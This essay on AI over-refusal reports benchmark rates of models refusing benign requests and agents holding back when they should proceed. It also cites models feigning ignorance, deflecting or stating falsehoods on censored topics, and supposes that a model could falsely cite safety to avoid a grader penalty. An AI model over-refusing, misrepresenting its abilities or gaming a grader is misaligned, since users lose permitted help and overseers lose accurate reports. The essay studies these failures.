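Refusing safe requests, or over-refusal, remains common in some areas. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions with nearly the same wording, making 141 prompts. The versions might ask for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, refused 57.9% of the benign versions.

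A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can identify dangerous prompts. A model that refuses 95% of the riskiest prompts and 90% of the benign ones barely distinguishes between them, so the researchers subtract the second rate from the first. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

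This measure credits a model for refusing the riskiest version of a prompt, even though safe-completion training would often favour a limited answer. Half of the 18 frontier models gave cautious partial help on those prompts, and counting refusals doesn't show whether that help was safe.

Some refusals don't come from the model. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. The provider's separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Weidener and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their own results, because 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code. A better training reward can't change what a separate filter blocks, just as it can't prevent a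 server fault.

Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Of the rewritten requests, 263 were not refused. So a safe and relevant answer was usually available, and safe-completion training is meant to make the model give that answer to the original request.

Agents have a similar problem when deciding whether to act. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Nearly half of the 106 test cases were designed to provoke over-refusal, so the 28.1% probably overstates how often models over-refuse in ordinary work.

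### When one kind of non-answer passes for another

The two meanings of "refusal" make benchmark results easy to misread. Another *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when the documents they receive are unreliable, not whether they decline dangerous requests. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also counts a model that lacks an answer as refusing. GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in this sense more often on harder questions, which would be a good sign in a test of knowledge but strange in a test of safety.

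During training, KARL's grader has to mark any reply without a phrase such as "I don't know" as correct or wrong, so it would probably score a safety refusal as a wrong answer. If a grader instead counted every refusal as an abstention, a model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by claiming that a harmless question was dangerous.

There is good evidence that models decline or deflect questions they could answer. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked Chinese open models about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. *Refusal Steering* (2025) has a separate category for "feigned ignorance", in which a model claims not to know well-documented facts.

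Counting explicit refusals misses many cases in which a model withholds an answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to political prompts in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing users to official channels. A model can also present a restriction as a missing ability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that readily assessed other companies but said the function was "not available" when asked about its own developer. That evidence comes from a single 86-turn conversation.

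Whether models do the opposite, citing safety when they don't know the answer, seems to be untested. Safe-completion training could encourage this, because "I don't know" is safe but not very helpful. With the invented scores above, it might score 0.1, while a polite safety refusal with alternatives scores 0.5. The grader should detect the false excuse on a benign question, but on a dual-use question the excuse is plausible and there is no answer to check for correctness.

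Son and colleagues found that models could at least separate the decision to decline from the reason they give. In small open models, the signals that distinguish ignorance from safety concerns appeared mainly in the last layers, after the shared signal for declining. In one example, the model cited a lack of information when the researchers added the knowledge-specific signal to its activations, and cited safety when they added the safety-specific one. They didn't test whether models give misleading reasons on their own.

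A direct test could ask the model equally sensitive questions, first as multiple choice to find out which answers it knows, and then in open-ended form. If the model cited safety more often on the open-ended questions whose multiple-choice versions it had got wrong, some of its safety refusals would probably be due to not knowing the answer.
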